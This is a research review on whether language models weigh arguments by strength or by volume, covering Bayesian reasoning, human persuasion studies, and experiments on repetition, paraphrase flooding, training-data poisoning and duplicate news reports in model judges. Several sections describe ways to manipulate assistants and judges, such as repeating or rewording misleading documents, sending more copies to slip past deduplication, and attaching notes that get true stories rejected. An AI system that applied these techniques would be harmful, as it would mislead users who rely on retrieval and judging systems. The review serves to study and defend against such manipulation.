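# Do Language Models Update on the Strength of Arguments or on Their Volume?

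## What separates the strength of an argument from its volume?

A language model is a computer program, trained on a very large body of text, that answers by continuing the text someone gives it. That text, the prompt, often contains more than a question. Search assistants add the web pages they find to the prompt before the model answers. A developer with two draft answers can paste both into the prompt of a model judge, a language model that decides which answer, claim or side is right or better. In debate, a proposed method for overseeing AI systems, two systems argue for opposing answers in front of a judge, which may also be a model. In each case, the model reads arguments or evidence and gives a judgment, which can depend on how good the material is or on how much of it there is.

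In ordinary life, strength and volume occur together often enough that a reader can use volume to judge an argument. True claims tend to collect more support than false ones, and a person with a good case usually has more to say for it. This shortcut fails when text is easy to produce, because then anyone can copy a report onto twenty websites or stretch one weak reason over a page.

In experiments, a model "updates" when its answer or stated probability changes after someone adds text to the prompt. Its parameters, the numbers fixed by training, stay the same. The crudest way to measure an update is to check whether the answer flips. *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models* (Ju, Chen and colleagues, 2025) counts a persuasion attempt as a success when the listening model ends up giving the false answer the persuader argued for. Counting flips is easy but misses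 most of the movement, since a drop from 51% to 49% confidence in an answer counts as a flip while a much larger drop from 99% to 55% does not. Comparing strength with volume therefore requires probabilities, either those the model states in words or those it assigns to the possible answers as it generates text.

Argument strength is how much an argument should change the probability a reader gives its conclusion, if the reader assesses it correctly. It depends on what the reader already knows, since a good argument that the reader has fully taken into account should not change that probability again. Argument volume is the amount of supporting text, which can increase in four ways: greater length, repetition, more passages or sources that support the claim, and more examples, such as solved cases from which the reader is to infer a rule. Added volume can also add evidence. A reader should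 be more confident after a second laboratory gets the same result, but not after seeing a second copy of the first laboratory's press release.

### Adding up evidence

Bayes' rule gives the standard of comparison. Take a claim H and a piece of evidence E. The odds of H are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so 50% is odds of 1 and 80% is odds of 4. The Bayes factor of E is the probability of seeing E if H is true, divided by the probability of seeing E if H is false. To update, multiply the odds by the Bayes factor. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

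log-odds after E = log-odds before E + log of the Bayes factor

The log-odds of a probability p is log(p/(1−p)), and the last term on the right is the weight of evidence, the change in log-odds that E produces. Percentages don't add in this way. A Bayes factor of 1.5 moves one reader from 50% to 60% and another from 95% to 96.6%. Both readers have received the same weight of evidence, although the second shift is much smaller in percentage points. An experimenter who compares percentage points across questions can therefore mistake a difference in starting points for a difference in how readily a model updates.

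Two pieces of evidence simply add up if they are independent given the truth, meaning that once we know what really happened, the errors in one don't help predict the errors in the other. Two honest witnesses to a robbery can meet this condition even though they will often agree, because both saw the same robber. When arguments are independent in this sense, volume is a good reason to change one's mind, and enough weak arguments will outweigh a strong one. It takes eight independent arguments with a Bayes factor of 1.5 each to outweigh one argument with a Bayes factor of 20.

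Real reports often share an origin and therefore share errors, a condition called source dependence. The usual correction is to ask for the effective number of sources, meaning how many independent sources a dependent set is worth. Suppose k people estimate the same quantity, each with error variance s², and the errors of any two have correlation r. The variance of their average is s²[1+(k−1)r]/k. The average of n independent estimates would have variance s²/n. Setting the two equal gives

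n = k/[1+(k−1)r]

When the correlation r between the sources' errors is 0, the k sources count in full, and when r is 1, they count as one. For values in between, the equivalent number of independent sources, n, never rises above 1/r, no matter how many sources are added. An unlimited supply of reports whose errors correlate at 0.6 is therefore worth less than two independent reports.

Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) state in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* that the formula requires normally distributed errors with a common variance and correlation. For yes-or-no reports it is only an approximation, which they check by calculating exactly what three agreeing reports from one source are worth when each is right 65% of the time. At a correlation of 0.3, the three are worth 1.70 independent reports, while the formula gives 1.88. At 0.6, they are worth 1.27, while the formula gives 1.36.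 In this case the formula somewhat overstates the value of dependent reports, but by much less than counting them as three independent reports would.

Here is what the arithmetic does to a reader who starts at 50%, with natural logarithms throughout.

| What the reader receives | Log-odds added | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| One argument with a Bayes factor of 20 | 3.00 | 95% |
| Five independent arguments of 1.5 each | 2.03 | 88% |
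| Five reports of 1.5 each, errors correlated at 0.6 (approximate) | 0.60 | 64% |
| One argument of 1.5, said five times | 0.41 | 60% |

The last three rows could look almost identical on the page, since each has five passages that support the same conclusion and are mildly convincing alone. The right answer runs from 60% if the passages are copies to 88% if they are independent arguments. The four passages after the first add 1.62 in log-odds if they are independent and nothing if they are copies, so an experiment that only counts passages cannot show whether a model responded well.

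Repeating a claim should leave its probability unchanged only when the repetition carries no information. If a colleague makes the same claim again a week later after checking it, the repetition is new evidence, even if the wording is the same. Similarly, a longer text may contain a detail that the shorter one left out, and that detail may be evidence. Only the part of the length that adds no content should leave the probability unchanged.

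### Who chose the arguments?

So far we have assumed that the reader sees whatever arguments exist. An advocate chooses which ones to present, and that changes how much evidence the number of arguments provides, even if all of them are true and none are copied.

Suppose ten equally strong considerations bear on a question, and each favours the true answer with probability 0.6, giving it a Bayes factor of 1.5. A neutral witness picks five of the ten at random, and all five favour the claim. That takes the listener from 50% to 88%, as in the table. Now suppose an advocate, who will present five favourable considerations if five exist, goes through all ten and presents five. A listener who looks only at the count learns only that at least five of the ten were favourable. The chance of that is 83% if the claim is true and 37% if it is false, a Bayes factor of about 2.3, so the listener should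 move only to 69%. With twenty considerations to choose from, the advocate will nearly always find five whether or not the claim is true, so the listener should move only to 51%.

The same reasoning can also lower the probability of a conclusion. If an advocate had ten considerations to choose from and offered only two, the listener can infer that the other eight pointed the other way, and the probability should fall to about 8%. This is one good reason for a weak case to count against its own conclusion. If these are the best arguments a motivated person could find, the rest were presumably worse.

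People seem to correct partly for advocacy. Catapano's *15 reasons you should read this article!* describes three experiments on endorsements and reviews. In one, 374 participants read either one or ten positive reviews of a restaurant, all by the same reviewer. Ten reviews made the reviewer seem more expert but also more biased. These impressions had opposite effects, and participants liked the restaurant no better after ten reviews than after one. The later journal article on this work, *Fifteen Reasons You Should Read This Paper* (2025), adds that extra arguments can clearly help or clearly hurt, depending on whether the audience cares more about expertise or about a lack of persuasive intent. Readers can make this rough correction for motive without working out how many arguments the advocate had to choose from.

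### What people do with strength and volume

Psychologists were separating the two long before there were language models to test, and most of the concepts come from them.

The cleanest experiment is on repetition. In *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977) had students rate how certain they were that each of 60 plausible statements, which most were unlikely to know, was true or false. There were three sessions, two weeks apart. Some statements appeared in every session and the others only once. Ratings of the repeated statements rose, whether the statements were true or false, and ratings of the others did not change. This rise is a repetition bias, a shift towards a claim because it was repeated, without new information. A statement's reappearance on an experimenter's list is no evidence of whether it is true.

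The task is harder when sources are dependent, because their reports do contain some new information. Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, asked participants to estimate an unknown number from computer-generated signals. In the correlated version, participants saw one signal directly, along with reports that each averaged that signal with a different new one. They knew how the reports were produced, so they could use a little algebra to recover the separate signals and weight them equally. A participant who instead averages the shared signal with three of these reports gives it a weight of 62.5%, when the correct weight is 25%. Many participants made roughly this mistake, called correlation neglect, while others came close to the correct answer.

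From these two results it would be natural to conclude that people make too much of quantity. Griffin and Tversky (1992), in *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence*, found them making too little of it. Participants judged whether a coin was biased towards heads or towards tails, with a bias of 60% either way, from samples that differed in size and in the share of heads. Correct log-odds depend only on the number of heads minus the number of tails. Three heads out of three leaves heads ahead by three, and so does ten heads out of seventeen; either sample should put the probability of a heads bias at 77%. Participants were much more confident after three out of three. Their confidence followed the extremeness of the proportion and paid too little regard to the number of spins behind it. (Griffin and Tversky's terms for these are "strength" and "weight". Their weight is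 the size or reliability of the sample, not the weight of evidence defined above, and their strength is only one ingredient of argument strength.)

Whether people give volume too much or too little weight depends on the form it takes. They lean towards believing a statement simply because they have met it before, but they give too little weight to a larger independent sample, which is the kind of volume that should affect their judgment.

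*The Effects of Involvement on Responses to Argument Quantity and Quality* (Petty and Cacioppo, 1984) reports the best-known experiment to vary the number and quality of arguments together. Undergraduates read either three or nine arguments for compulsory final examinations, and the arguments were either strong or weak. Some students read that the examinations would start the next year, which would affect them, and others that they would start in ten years, which would not. Among students who would not be affected, nine arguments persuaded more than three regardless of quality. Among those who would be, nine strong arguments persuaded more than three strong ones, but nine weak arguments persuaded less than three weak ones. Simply adding up the evidence would not produce this last result, since even a weak argument for a conclusion should not count against it. The students may have seen the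 text as the work of an advocate and taken nine weak arguments as a sign that the advocate had no better ones, though the experiment did not test that explanation.

Petty and Cacioppo built a theory around this pattern. *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* proposes that people who are motivated and able to think about a message judge its arguments, while people who lack either motivation or ability rely on cues, including the number of arguments. Petty and Cacioppo don't regard relying on cues as stupid, since nobody can examine every message that arrives in a day, and a rule such as "more reasons, better case" takes almost no effort to apply.

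Testing length on its own required a different experiment, because nine arguments contain more content than three. In *Access to Attitude-Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion*, Wood, Kallgren and Preisler (1985) wrote long and short versions of three strong and three weak arguments against environmental preservation. The long versions ran to about 160 words and the short ones to about 80 or slightly fewer, with essentially the same information, and readers in a pretest rated the two versions alike in strength. At an earlier session, 120 students had listed what they knew and had done about the environment. Those who could list a lot were moved by the quality of the arguments and hardly at all by length. On a 15-point scale where higher meant less favourable to preservation, their opinions averaged roughly 4.0 after the strong message and 2.8 after the weak one. Students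 who could list little were moved by length, averaging roughly 5.4 after long messages and 3.9 after short ones. They also tended to find the weak arguments slightly more persuasive, but this difference was not statistically significant.

When Wood and colleagues asked the students to rate how valid the message was, even those with little knowledge rated the strong version clearly higher. These less knowledgeable students could tell which arguments were better, but their opinions did not reflect it. Judging an argument's strength and being moved in proportion to it are evidently separate abilities, so they need separate tests.

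The evidence in this literature is mixed. In the length experiment, the comparisons within each group matched the theory's predictions, but the overall interaction between length and knowledge was not significant. An older result seems to conflict with Petty and Cacioppo's. Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing and the Use of Source Versus Message*, found that six arguments changed more minds than two only among readers with something at stake; the others responded to how likable the speaker was. The two findings are compatible if uninvolved readers use whichever cue is most readily available, but that explanation makes the theory's predictions somewhat less specific. *Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments* reports a follow-up that used nine or three arguments of moderate quality and let some students vote on their own examination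 questions. The follow-up found no significant main effect on any measure.

There have been hardly any replications of the 1984 experiment, according to Radboud University's *The quality and quantity of arguments*, which describes a three-year project that began in June 2026. The project will attempt four replications and then combine all the replications in a meta-analysis. *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat* replicated a related finding with 1,219 people at nine sites. It confirmed that the effect of argument quality depends on how much a person enjoys thinking, but the effect was much smaller than in the original study. The concepts are therefore better supported than the effect sizes.

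Researchers in this tradition pick their arguments by pretest, counting an argument as strong if it draws mostly favourable thoughts from people who consider it carefully. *A Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo's 'Strong' And 'Weak'* (2002) contrasts that procedure with one that would judge the arguments by a norm. The pretest measures how persuasive an argument is when people consider it carefully, which may differ from how much the argument should change the probability they assign to its conclusion. An experiment in *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model* suggests that these materials also confound strength with valence, roughly whether the argument mentions something pleasant or unpleasant. For example, the weak message about the environment included the claims that a third world war would destroy most life on the planet and that burning coal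 would worsen the air. Readers may have resisted it because it was poorly reasoned or because it was grim.

### Three ways to test

An experimenter who wants to know which of the two a reader follows, human or machine, has a choice of three designs.

One way to separate strength from volume is to vary the volume and hold the content fixed. The experimenter repeats the claim, pads the answer, or pastes in five copies of a report, then checks whether the judgment moves. It should not, so any consistent shift is an error, and the size of the shift in log-odds measures that error. Content is hard to hold fixed, though. A rewrite that doubles the length usually adds a new detail or a more confident tone, which is why Wood and colleagues had readers rate both versions beforehand. A null result also doesn't show that the subject responds to strength, because a subject that ignores everything would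 get the same result.

One way to separate strength from volume is to hold volume fixed and vary quality, giving the model the same number of arguments at the same length but with better or worse reasons. This shows whether strength affects the model's answer at all, but judging whether it affects the answer enough requires a measure of each argument's strength. In constructed problems, the experimenter sets the reliability of each report and can compute the exact Bayes factor. Natural arguments don't allow this calculation, so researchers use human ratings or whether the conclusion is true. Truth is a poor stand-in for strength in any single case, because bad arguments for true conclusions are common.

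The remaining design crosses volume with quality, as Petty and Cacioppo did with the number of arguments and Wood and colleagues did with length. Every level of volume appears with every level of quality, so researchers can compare the two effects on the same scale and measure how much extra text makes up for a worse argument. They can also detect interactions that neither simpler design can, such as nine weak arguments persuading less than three. This design needs more conditions and more data, and it has the measurement problems of both simpler designs. When the correct answer for every cell can be computed, though, only this design can show that a reader responds to volume exactly when volume has evidential value.

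## Does repeating a claim make a model more likely to accept it?

Repetition is the simplest kind of volume to test because we know in advance that a pure copy of a claim should not change a model's response. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested 13 language models by setting repetition against the identity of the source, which may deserve weight.

The researchers started from 373 fictional people, buildings, organisations and other entities, each with a table of facts, and made copies that differ in a single value. This gave them 7,440 conflicting pairs. For example, two tables about a small business owner named Sarah Kim differ only in her date of birth, which is 15 October 1986 in one and 14 August 1987 in the other. The prompt contains both tables and a question about when Kim was born, with the two dates as answers A and B. Kim is fictional, so no model can have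 learned her birthday in training. When the prompt named no sources, the models picked the altered values between 49% and 54% of the time, about as often as the originals.

Each table can also carry a source, likewise invented: a government office such as the Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights, a newspaper, a private person or a social media user. To find out how much the names matter, Schuster and colleagues compared each model's answers with and without them:

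source preference = P(A | tables with sources) − P(A | tables without sources)

P(A) is the probability of answer A divided by the combined probability of A and B. For example, if the probability of the registry's date rises from 50% to 58% once the prompt says which table comes from the registry and which from a social media user, the preference for the registry is 8 percentage points. Many models lean towards the table in a particular position, so every prompt was run with the tables in both orders.

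The 13 models come from the Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families and have between 3 and 72 billion parameters, which anyone can download. They gave the most probability to tables from government offices, then newspapers, then individuals, and 11 of the 13 ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. Every model also gave more probability to a table with any named source than to one marked "No source available". The test of repetition only needs a stable preference that extra copies might overturn, whether or not government offices deserve their advantage.

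### More sources or more text?

Schuster and colleagues then matched a government office against social media users and gave the users' version extra support in three ways. The shifts below are average percentage-point changes in source preference compared with one table on each side.

| Support for the social media version | Users | Copies of the table | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two users, each with a separate table | 2 | 2 | 33.9 |
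| Two users named above one table | 2 | 1 | 6.2 |
| One user's table, shown twice | 1 | 2 | 30.0 |

Together with the starting point of one user and one table, these conditions vary the number of users and the number of copies independently. Adding a second copy of the table shifts the answer by 30 points with one user and by about 28 with two. Adding a second user shifts it by 6 points with one copy and by about 4 with two. The second figure in each pair is approximate because it comes from subtracting averages of absolute shifts. Almost all of the movement therefore comes from the second copy. All 13 models favoured the users' version whenever its table appeared twice, and they stayed with the government office when the two users shared a table.

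This is nearly the opposite of the correct response to the evidence. A Bayes factor of 4 would raise a claim's probability from 50% to 80%, a rise of 30 points. But a second copy from the same user has a Bayes factor of 1, so it should not change the probability, and only a second user could add real support.

Earlier studies found that models tend to follow the majority, but they did not separate the number of sources from the number of times the text appears. Testing only the version with two users and two tables would lead to the same conclusion here, and it would be mostly wrong. A model may give a second username little weight because it adds only a few words to a table's header, but in that case the model would still be responding to the amount of text.

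The shift towards the repeated table was even larger when neither side named a source, which suggests that a credible name offsets some of the effect of repetition.

### Can a warning or further training remove the bias?

The simplest remedy is to warn the model about repetition. Schuster and colleagues added an instruction to identify the sources behind each option and assess their credibility, ending with "Simple repetition of information should not influence your choice." Answers moved back towards the government office. In the Qwen models they moved further when the second table was a repeat than when it came from a second user, as they should. The warning usually did not restore the original order of sources, but it did in the largest Llama model, which has 70 billion parameters.

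The other remedy is to train the bias out, which they tried on one of the smallest models, Gemma-3-4B. The method uses two versions of it. One, the teacher, stays fixed. The other, the student, starts out identical and gains a small set of trainable parameters. Each training example consists of two prompts about the same conflict: U, with one table per side, and R, in which one of the tables, chosen at random, appears twice. Training minimises

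L = λ · D(teacher on U ‖ student on U) + (1 − λ) · D(teacher on U ‖ student on R)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, which is zero when they are identical. The term with λ keeps the student's answers to ordinary prompts where they were. The remaining term penalises the student when its answer to the repeated prompt differs from the teacher's answer to the unrepeated one, so the student learns to answer as if the extra copy weren't there. With λ set to 0.2, this term has four times the weight. A final 200 training steps used only the term for ordinary prompts, to protect the original source preferences. The method needs no correct answers and no decision about which sources deserve belief, because the target is always the model's own answer without repetition.

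The training examples used only newspapers and private persons as sources. The test used government offices and social media users, along with entities that the model had not seen in training. When the trained model also received the instruction to consider credibility, the shift caused by repetition fell from 33.2 to 7.2 points in conflicts between government and social media. In conflicts between a government office and no source, it fell from 45.9 to 9.6, a reduction of 79%. The preference for the government office fell from 29.6 to 21.5. These figures don't separate the effect of training from that of the instruction.

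It is also unclear how the trained model handles real corroboration. In every training pair, the additional table was an exact copy, and the right response was to ignore it. A model that learned to ignore any passage that agrees with an earlier one would do equally well in training, but it would then ignore agreement even when it is evidence.

The experiment has other limits. Schuster and colleagues tested only open-weight models, measured the probabilities of the two answer letters, and did not let the models reason before answering. The repetition test also had no option to decline, even though two contradictory, unsourced tables give no grounds for choosing between them. When an experiment on source preferences offered "Can't be answered", Qwen2.5-32B gave it an average probability of 59% on unsourced conflicts and OLMo-2-7B gave it 0.2%. When a model must choose between two equally plausible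 dates, a small influence can decide the answer. Repetition might have less effect when the model already has good reason to prefer the other answer.

### Repetition against an answer the model already has

Hu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable*, tested six open models with up to 7 billion parameters on ordinary quiz questions. They added a sentence asserting a different answer from the model's own and repeated it word for word up to 1,000 times. Some answers flipped almost immediately, some flipped only after many repetitions, and others never flipped.

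Their explanation starts with attention, a mechanism that, at the position where the model has to answer, takes a weighted average of information from all earlier positions. As the number of copies grows, the copies come to dominate that average, which settles at a fixed value because the copies are identical. Hu and colleagues prove that the same holds through every later layer of the network, under assumptions that include an unlimited context window and a common method of encoding word positions. The model's final scores for the two answers therefore settle too, and so does the difference between them, which is the log-odds of one answer against the other. Enough repetition will flip the model's answer if, and only if, this limit favours the repeated answer.

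Independent reports, by contrast, would keep adding to the log-odds, and enough of them would overturn any prior answer. Hu and colleagues conclude that repeated assertions do not act as accumulating evidence. That is right for very large numbers of copies, but it doesn't show that the models are free of repetition bias, since further copies should cause no shift at all and a shift that levels off can still be large. The effect of the thousandth copy also tells us little about the effect of the second, where Schuster and colleagues found their 30-point effect.

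At 1,000 repetitions, the sign of the calculated limit matched the model's preference in 80% to 86% of cases on average, depending on whether the original and repeated answers were right or wrong. The calculation uses the model's internal state at 1,000 repetitions, so this result is more a check on the analysis than a prediction of which answers the model will abandon.

Someone who wants to influence a search assistant with misinformation is more likely to rewrite the same article several times than to repeat one sentence a thousand times. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) compared the effect of rewritten copies with that of different documents, using contested yes-or-no questions such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory. The models read either increasing numbers of different documents or increasing numbers of paraphrases of a single document. The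 documents were paragraphs from the web that opposed the answer the model gave without them. Across four models, different documents flipped between 63% and 68% of answers, and paraphrases flipped between 70% and 77%. Paraphrases flipped more answers in every model, including a closed one from Google's Gemini 2.5 family.

However, when answers flipped, it took an average of 1.3 to 1.5 different documents, compared with 1.7 to 2.2 paraphrases. In Llama-3.1-70B, one or two different documents were more effective than the same number of paraphrases, but paraphrases overtook them as the number grew.

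It would be surprising if repetition really had more effect than fresh support, and the experiment doesn't rule out two other explanations. A version of GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and its prose may have been clearer than the web text, three quarters of which the automatic graders had rated as weak. The paraphrased sets may also have been larger, since the questions had fewer than five documents per side on average, while the supply of paraphrases is unlimited. It is safer to conclude that these models discounted paraphrases far too little.

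Asking the models to reason step by step changed their probabilities by less than half a point on average. This is limited evidence about reasoning, because the request came after the models had already answered. Showing the models one document for each side first had a larger effect. They changed their answers much less often, and each further paraphrase added less. In this setup, different documents influenced Llama-3.1-70B more than paraphrases did, as they should, but the smaller models did not consistently show this pattern.

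Koopman (2026), in *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, cites earlier work in which duplicating a passage word for word did not significantly change how often answers were correct, although it changed which passage the model credited. This result is compatible with some repetition bias, because repetition could make an answer more probable without changing which answer the model gives.

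### Illusory truth in language models

Other studies copy psychology experiments on the illusory truth effect, which is people's tendency to believe a statement more after seeing it repeated. *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models* (Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2023) tested for the effect in 1,000 people and 1,000 simulated participants, each a separate run of the now obsolete GPT-3 model text-davinci-003. Participants rated 32 statements, such as "The Slateford Aqueduct has 100 arches", for truth, interest, sentiment or importance. They then rated a second set of 32, half of which they had already seen. The model has no memory between prompts, so its second prompt began with a list of the earlier statements and its ratings of them.

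For a statement that would otherwise get a middling truth rating, having seen it before raised the rating on a six-point scale by 0.26 points in people and 0.54 in GPT-3. Repetition did not reliably change ratings of interest, sentiment or importance in either group. Truth ratings did not rise if the participant had also rated the statement for truth the first time. GPT-3 may simply have copied its earlier truth rating, which was still in the prompt.

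The result does not carry over uniformly to newer models. In *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026) had four models act as social media users scrolling through five short feeds of four posts each. One statement appeared in every feed. The model then rated that statement and three new ones on a seven-point scale. The figures are the differences in ratings between repeated and new statements, based on about 336,000 ratings.

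| Model | Truth | Importance | Interest | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.08 | +0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.01 | +1.18 | +0.53 | +0.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.11 | −0.32 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 (not significant) | 0.00 (not significant) | −0.26 | −0.08 |

Only Gemma resembled the human pattern, in which repetition raises ratings of truth more than any other rating. In Qwen, importance ratings rose even more than truth ratings, which Bouleimen and colleagues interpreted as a mere exposure effect, where familiarity raises ratings in general. Llama rated repeated statements slightly truer but less important, less interesting and less cheerful. GPT-5-nano, the only closed model, showed no effect on truth ratings and rated repeated statements slightly less interesting.

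The distinction between illusory truth and mere exposure matters for simulating human psychology, but Qwen's full-point rise on the truth scale is as relevant as Gemma's to whether repetition makes a model more likely to accept a claim. The other two models did not show the bias, so it is not inevitable. All four models are small, though, and the differences between them could come from training, size or the task. The other posts in the feed accounted for about a quarter of the variation in ratings, as much as the statements themselves.

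Both experiments compare statements the model has seen with statements it has not, so they don't show whether five appearances have more effect than one. Even a single appearance in someone's feed is arguably a small amount of testimony that the statement is true. The role-play also complicates the results, because a model that imitates a person well may imitate human bias too.

### When both answers are right

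In the conflicts so far, real extra support for one answer would be evidence against the other. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) uses questions with two correct answers, so more support for one is no reason to reject the other. For example, a good reply to "When was Michael Jordan born?" gives both 1963 for the basketball player and 1956 for the professor. The paper's dataset, RAMDocs, varies how many documents support each answer.

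For one test, Wang and colleagues selected 200 questions with two correct answers. One answer always had a single supporting document, while the other had one, two or three. All the documents were relevant and accurate, and a reply counted as correct only if it contained both answers. When Llama 3.3 70B read all the documents together, its accuracy fell by up to 8% as the imbalance grew. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to the model's tendency to favour the better-supported answer and leave out the other. Because the extra documents were different texts, they could justify more confidence in the answer they supported, but they did not justify omitting the other one.

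A companion test kept one document for each correct answer and added one to three documents in which a false answer had replaced the true one. Accuracy fell by 46%. The drop is much larger but a less clear sign of bias, because a reader who can't tell that the documents are doctored has some reason to take three of them more seriously than one.

Wang and colleagues also tried to keep the number of documents from influencing the answer initially. They gave each document to a separate copy of the model, which answered from that document alone. The copies then saw a summary of all the answers and could revise their own in up to three rounds. This reduced the loss in accuracy when some answers had more supporting documents than others. On the full dataset, which mixes ambiguous questions with false and irrelevant documents, Llama's accuracy rose only slightly, from 32.6% to 34.4%.

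### Repetition during training

All these experiments repeated text in the prompt, where its influence ends with the conversation. Text can also be repeated in the training data, which determines the model's parameters. Nothing in that data marks a passage as a copy, and training rewards the model for predicting whatever text tends to come next, so the model can learn to repeat a falsehood that appears often.

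In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) continued training Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on passages about 52 facts. Each fact had a true version and a plausible false one, such as Paris or Marseille as the capital of France. The passages were written in the style of news, encyclopedias, forums and other sources, and the researchers varied the share that gave the false version.

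| Share of false passages | False answers afterwards |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90–100% | over 55%, up to about 64% in the 7B model |

As the share of false passages rose, the models replaced correct answers with false ones. Unclear answers mostly stayed between 25% and 35%, so the models didn't become more hesitant. When true and false passages were equal in number, well under half of the answers were false, which may reflect what the models had learned in their original training.

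Models also switched abruptly, preferring the true answer through a long stretch of training and then changing within a short one. When all the passages were false, a shift was visible after about 1,000 of the 12,000 training steps. But the false training did not always erase the original fact. When Churina and colleagues copied internal activity from the model before this training into the same place in the model afterwards, they recovered the correct answer in up to 57% of cases.

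Because the design varied the share of false text, adding false passages always meant removing true ones, so the results can't separate the effect of repeating the falsehood from the effect of repeating the truth less often. The training text also contained only these facts, whereas in ordinary training a false claim would be a tiny part of a large, varied collection. We don't know how many copies it would take for a model to accept the claim under those conditions, or in models larger than 7 billion parameters.

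## Do models discount reports that come from the same source?

A model that keeps learning from the news encounters many claims more than once, often because several newspapers have printed the same agency story. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, found a near-copy from another outlet for 19% of 200,000 English-language articles. They then tested whether model judges count such copies as separate confirmations. Schuster and colleagues had shown that a second copy can settle a conflict between two sources. In the new tests, nothing contradicted the claim, and in some conditions the prompt included an explicit statement that the copies shared an origin.

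Each prompt contained one or more one-sentence reports, for example that Ta Tasken was born in Lima, each preceded by the name of a news outlet. The judge had to say whether the claim was true or false. The people and outlets were invented, so the judges could rely only on the reports. Without a report they accepted almost no claims, and with reports they accepted true and false claims at nearly the same rate. The table shows the share of 80 false claims that each judge accepted.

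| Judge | 1 report | 3 copies | 5 copies | 10 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 6% | 71% | 55% | 44% |
| phi4 (14 billion parameters) | 21% | 90% | 78% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 86% | 85% |

When three copies replaced a single report, each of the two small models switched from rejecting to accepting more than 50 of the 80 claims, and neither switched the other way on any claim. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted nearly every claim after a single report, so copies could barely raise its acceptance rate. Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance rate rose from 64% to 76%, which was not statistically significant, but the forced choice between true and false hid part of the copies' effect. When the judges could also answer "Unsure", Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 11% of the claims after one report and 59% after three copies.

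Prior knowledge protected the judges to some extent. For false claims about well-known facts, three copies raised phi4's acceptance only from 7% to 24%.

The small judges accepted fewer claims after ten copies of a report than after three. The longer prompt could explain this, so Metales and colleagues placed three copies among seven reports on other subjects, which made the prompt as long as one with ten copies. phi4 still accepted 93% of the claims, so length does not explain its drop. Llama's acceptance rate fell to 40%, so length might explain the drop in that model.

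Attributing all three copies to the same outlet cut acceptance to 62% in phi4 and to zero in Llama. Llama evidently responded to the number of outlets, and phi4 to the number of both outlets and copies. In Schuster and colleagues' experiment, extra copies accounted for nearly all of the effect and extra users for very little, so neither pattern holds for models in general.

Wording also affected how often models accepted a claim. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted every claim when three outlets reported it in different words, compared with 76% for identical copies. Llama instead accepted fewer claims when the wording differed, only 34%. Different wording is some evidence of separate reporting, but weak evidence now that a language model can reword an article in seconds.

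### Telling the judge about the copies

These results don't yet show how large the judges' error was, because a reader can't be certain that matching reports are copies, and an editor's decision to reprint a story is slight evidence for it. To remove the doubt about copying, Metales and colleagues added a note saying that all the reports were reprints of one wire story and therefore one source. A judge that treats the note as true should give three copies about the same weight as a single report.

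The note had no statistically significant effect on the small judges. phi4 accepted 82% of the claims with the note and 90% without it. After a single report, it had accepted only 21%. Llama accepted 74% with the note and 71% without it.

Gemini 2.5 Pro overreacted. With the note, it accepted none of the false claims, down from 64% after a single report, and none of the true claims about invented people. The forced choice again accounts for part of this. When "Unsure" was available, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it for every claim that came with the note, close to its rate of about 89% after a single report.

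A table of origins, which listed the same wire-story number beside each outlet, had about the same effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro as the note. The table came with no instruction, but it lowered acceptance more than the note did in Gemini 2.5 Flash (to 49%, compared with 79% with the note) and in Llama (to 42%, compared with 74%). Like the note, it had no effect on phi4.

A false note that the copies were independent did not significantly raise Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance rate, but a note that three differently worded reports were rewrites of one story lowered it from 100% to 36%. This asymmetry is safe if misinformation is the only concern, but anyone who can attach a note like the second one to a true story can probably get the story rejected.

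### Removing the copies first

If a judge ignores the note, a developer can remove the copies before the judge sees them. Metales and colleagues grouped near-identical articles into chains and showed the judge only the earliest report from each chain. They tested this in a simulated news stream where every false claim arrived as one original report and ten copies. The share of false claims that the judges accepted fell by 10 to 24 percentage points, while acceptance of true claims fell by at most 4.2 points on average. The gain was smallest for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which usually accepted a claim after a single report.

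Many lies still got through because the filter has to catch every copy. The text comparison recognises 92% of lightly edited reprints. If its misses are independent, the chance that it misses at least one of ten is 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or 57%. A missed copy then looks to the judge like a second source. An attacker can make a miss more likely by sending more copies.

The text comparison missed reworded copies, linking none of 200 articles to the versions that phi4 had rewritten. Metales and colleagues therefore added a test based on names, dates, figures and quotations. A rewrite keeps most of these details, while an independent report of the same event usually adds new ones. The test treats a later article as a copy if fewer than 40% of its details are new. It caught 91% of the plain rewrites and 74% of those to which phi4 had added invented details, and it wrongly flagged one of 100 pairs of independent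 reports.

The last experiment ran both detectors on 15,084 news articles into which the researchers had inserted the claims.

| | phi4, all reports | phi4, one per chain | Llama 3.2, all reports | Llama 3.2, one per chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lies spread by copies | 57% | 9% | 56% | 7% |
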